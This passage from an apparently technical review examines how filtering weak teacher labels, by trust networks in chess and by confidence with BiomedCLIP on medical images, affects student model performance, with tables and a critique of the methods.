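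The chess experiments test more cleanly why the selected data help. The trust network tended to select easier puzzles, and students trained on its selections sometimes beat students trained on true labels. To separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the selection, the paper kept the trusted puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions. The largest student scored 43.6%, compared with 44.1% with the teacher's moves and 39.9% with official solutions to randomly chosen puzzles. Most of its advantage over true labels therefore came from the choice of puzzles it was trained on. The official solutions gave slightly worse results than the teacher's moves because some moves that the dataset counted as wrong were strong alternatives.

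Easiness explains only part of this. Training on randomly chosen puzzles with the same mix of difficulty raised the 1.7-billion-parameter student from 22.1% to 24.8%, close to the 25.4% with trusted labels, but lowered the 14-billion-parameter student from 38.1% to 35.9%.

### The true labels it requires

The trust network needs true labels, though not always for the target data. For chess, the labeled puzzles came from the same collection as the unlabeled ones. In a separate test, the network ranked correct moves above wrong ones 76% of the time after training on 100 labeled puzzles, 84% with 1,000, 89% with 10,000 and 96% with 50,000. The chess teachers also needed 10,000 labeled puzzles before they could produce usable moves.

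The labeled data must have the same answer format as the target. A network trained on chess ranked multiple-choice answers correctly only 56% of the time. For multiple choice and math, the paper used true answers to decide how many labels to keep, but not which ones.

Someone with enough labels to train the network could also train the student on them. The chess comparison with true labels comes close to testing this, and the trusted labels gave better results for four of the eight students. None of the multiple-choice comparisons trains the student on the labeled MMLU questions, so it is unclear how much the weak labels add to training on those questions.

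A user without true answers for the target data would need another way to set the cutoff. The paper's solution resembles Vishwakarma and colleagues' rule. The user labels a small calibration set and chooses the lowest trust cutoff θ for which

measured error + √[log(1/δ) / (2m)] ≤ accepted error

Here m is the number of calibration examples above the cutoff, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With 3,000 labeled chess puzzles and both the accepted error and δ set to 0.1, the cutoff was 0.895, which kept 16% of the unlabeled pool. Fewer than 10% of those labels were wrong. About 470 calibration examples were above the cutoff, giving a safety margin of 4.9 points, so the measured error had to be about 5% or lower.

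Strictly speaking, this guarantee applies only to a single cutoff fixed in advance. The procedure compared 3,000 cutoffs, and allowing for that raises the lowest possible bound to 15%, so no cutoff qualifies.

### Turning each student into the next teacher

Trust filtering can also be repeated along a chain of models. The paper started with the smallest Qwen model as the teacher and trained a larger student on its filtered chess labels. That student then taught a still larger one, and so on up to 14 billion parameters.

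| Training | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels, directly from the 0.6B teacher | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Random labels, chain | 30.1% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Trusted labels, directly from the 0.6B teacher | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Trusted labels, chain | 36.9% | 40.1% | 48.2% |

The chain's advantage over direct training grew from 1.5 to 4.1 points with trusted labels. With random labels, it shrank from 3.1 points to about 1. Part of the final gain comes from a better last teacher, since trusted labels taken directly from an ordinary 8B teacher gave 46.1%.

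Chess may be a favorable case, because Burns and colleagues also improved their chess results using intermediate models without a filter, but the same approach gave only small gains on language tasks and none on predicting people's preferences. Each link in a trust-filtered chain needs labeled puzzles for its trust network, so the improvement doesn't come from weak labels alone.

### Medical images: when filtering helps

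In medicine, the outside labeler is often a general model that matches images with text, and the student is a small network that a clinic could run. In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) used BiomedCLIP, a fixed model trained on biomedical figures and their captions, to label small patches of lymph-node tissue as cancerous or not. They mixed these weak labels with varying numbers of expert labels. The table gives the student's area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that it scores a random cancerous patch above a random healthy one.

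| Expert labels | Expert labels only | With 1,000 weak labels | With 50,000 weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.830 | 0.846 |
| 20 | 0.662 | 0.829 | 0.851 |
| 50 | 0.832 | 0.834 | 0.846 |
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.855 | 0.851 |
| 500 | 0.922 | 0.885 | 0.844 |
| 5,000 | 0.970 | 0.954 | 0.874 |

Weak labels helped greatly with 10 expert labels but hurt with 100 or more. They began to hurt once a student trained only on expert labels surpassed BiomedCLIP's own AUC of about 0.84. Larger students had a similar limit. Across six networks with 8 to 89 million parameters, the best result with at most 50 expert labels was always between 0.841 and 0.865.

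Xu and colleagues describe the student's error as

α / (E + λW)^β + δ / (1 + γE)^ρ + ε

where E and W are the numbers of expert and weak labels and the Greek letters are constants. The first term is the error from having too little data, which either kind of label reduces. The second comes from BiomedCLIP's systematic mistakes, which only expert labels can correct. The last, ε, is unavoidable.

They then filtered the weak labels by confidence, keeping "cancer" labels when BiomedCLIP gave cancer a probability of at least 0.70 and "healthy" labels when that probability was at most 0.03. About 51% of the images passed, and label accuracy rose from 72.8% to 83.6%. Filtering lowered AUC by 0.005 to 0.007 with 20 or fewer expert labels, but raised it by 0.01 to 0.03 with 50 or more.

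They explain that when expert labels are few, the student's performance is limited mainly by the amount of data, so losing half of it does harm. With more expert labels, the main problem is systematic mistakes, which the filter reduces. The first part of this explanation is less convincing than the second. If errors are independent and equally common in both classes, the paper's formula for the information in a weak label implies that 100 unfiltered labels carry as much information as about 16 expert labels, and the 51 that pass the filter as much as about 18. Filtering should then help even when data are scarce. The measured loss is small enough that it could be noise, or the unequal limits may have changed the balance between the classes.

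With more expert labels, the gain from filtering is also only relative to using unfiltered weak labels. Adding 50,000 weak labels to 500 expert labels lowered AUC by 0.078, so an improvement of at most 0.03 from filtering would still leave the student with a lower AUC than training on the expert labels alone.

### The same error rate, different harm

To test whether the share of wrong labels explains the limit, Xu and colleagues flipped true labels at random until 27.2% were wrong, the same share as BiomedCLIP's. Students trained on 50,000 of these labels reached an AUC of 0.938 to 0.958, compared with 0.841 to 0.854 for BiomedCLIP's labels. Two sets of pseudo-labels with the same share of wrong labels can therefore train very different students, because random mistakes largely cancel out but a student can learn mistakes that follow a pattern.

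The result was the opposite on chest X-rays, where BiomedCLIP's labels scored about 0.03 to 0.04 higher than randomly flipped ones. The X-rays can show any of 14 conditions, most of them rare, so random flips create far more false positives than there are true cases. BiomedCLIP labeled each image only as normal or abnormal, but its labels were still more informative than the flipped ones.

Xu and colleagues compared ways of weighting 5,000 weak labels for photographs of skin lesions. One weighted each label by BiomedCLIP's confidence. Another, Co-teaching, trains two student networks and rejects weak labels with high losses, so the labels it keeps depend on the students.

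| Expert labels | Expert labels only | Equal weights | Weighted by confidence | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.555 | 0.576 | 0.592 | 0.554 |
| 100 | 0.656 | 0.594 | 0.568 | 0.605 |
| 500 | 0.812 | 0.597 | 0.615 | 0.720 |
| 1,000 | 0.854 | 0.624 | 0.664 | 0.755 |

Confidence weighting changed AUC by 0.04 or less. Co-teaching recovered much more AUC when there were many expert labels, presumably because the students had learned enough from them to detect BiomedCLIP's errors. It did not help with 10 expert labels, and with 100 or more it still did worse than training without the weak labels.

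Xu and colleagues therefore recommend first deciding whether to use weak labels at all. Their rule is to train one student only on expert labels and another almost entirely on weak ones, and to add weak labels only if the second does better on held-out expert labels. The rule correctly predicted whether weak labels would help or hurt in 39 of 42 settings on skin and chest images, including all 30 where the effect was statistically clear. However, a separate test of different prompts gave a result that is hard to reconcile with the rest. With 100 expert labels on the skin images, the original prompt's weak labels raised AUC by 0.053, whereas in the main experiment they lowered it by 0.051.
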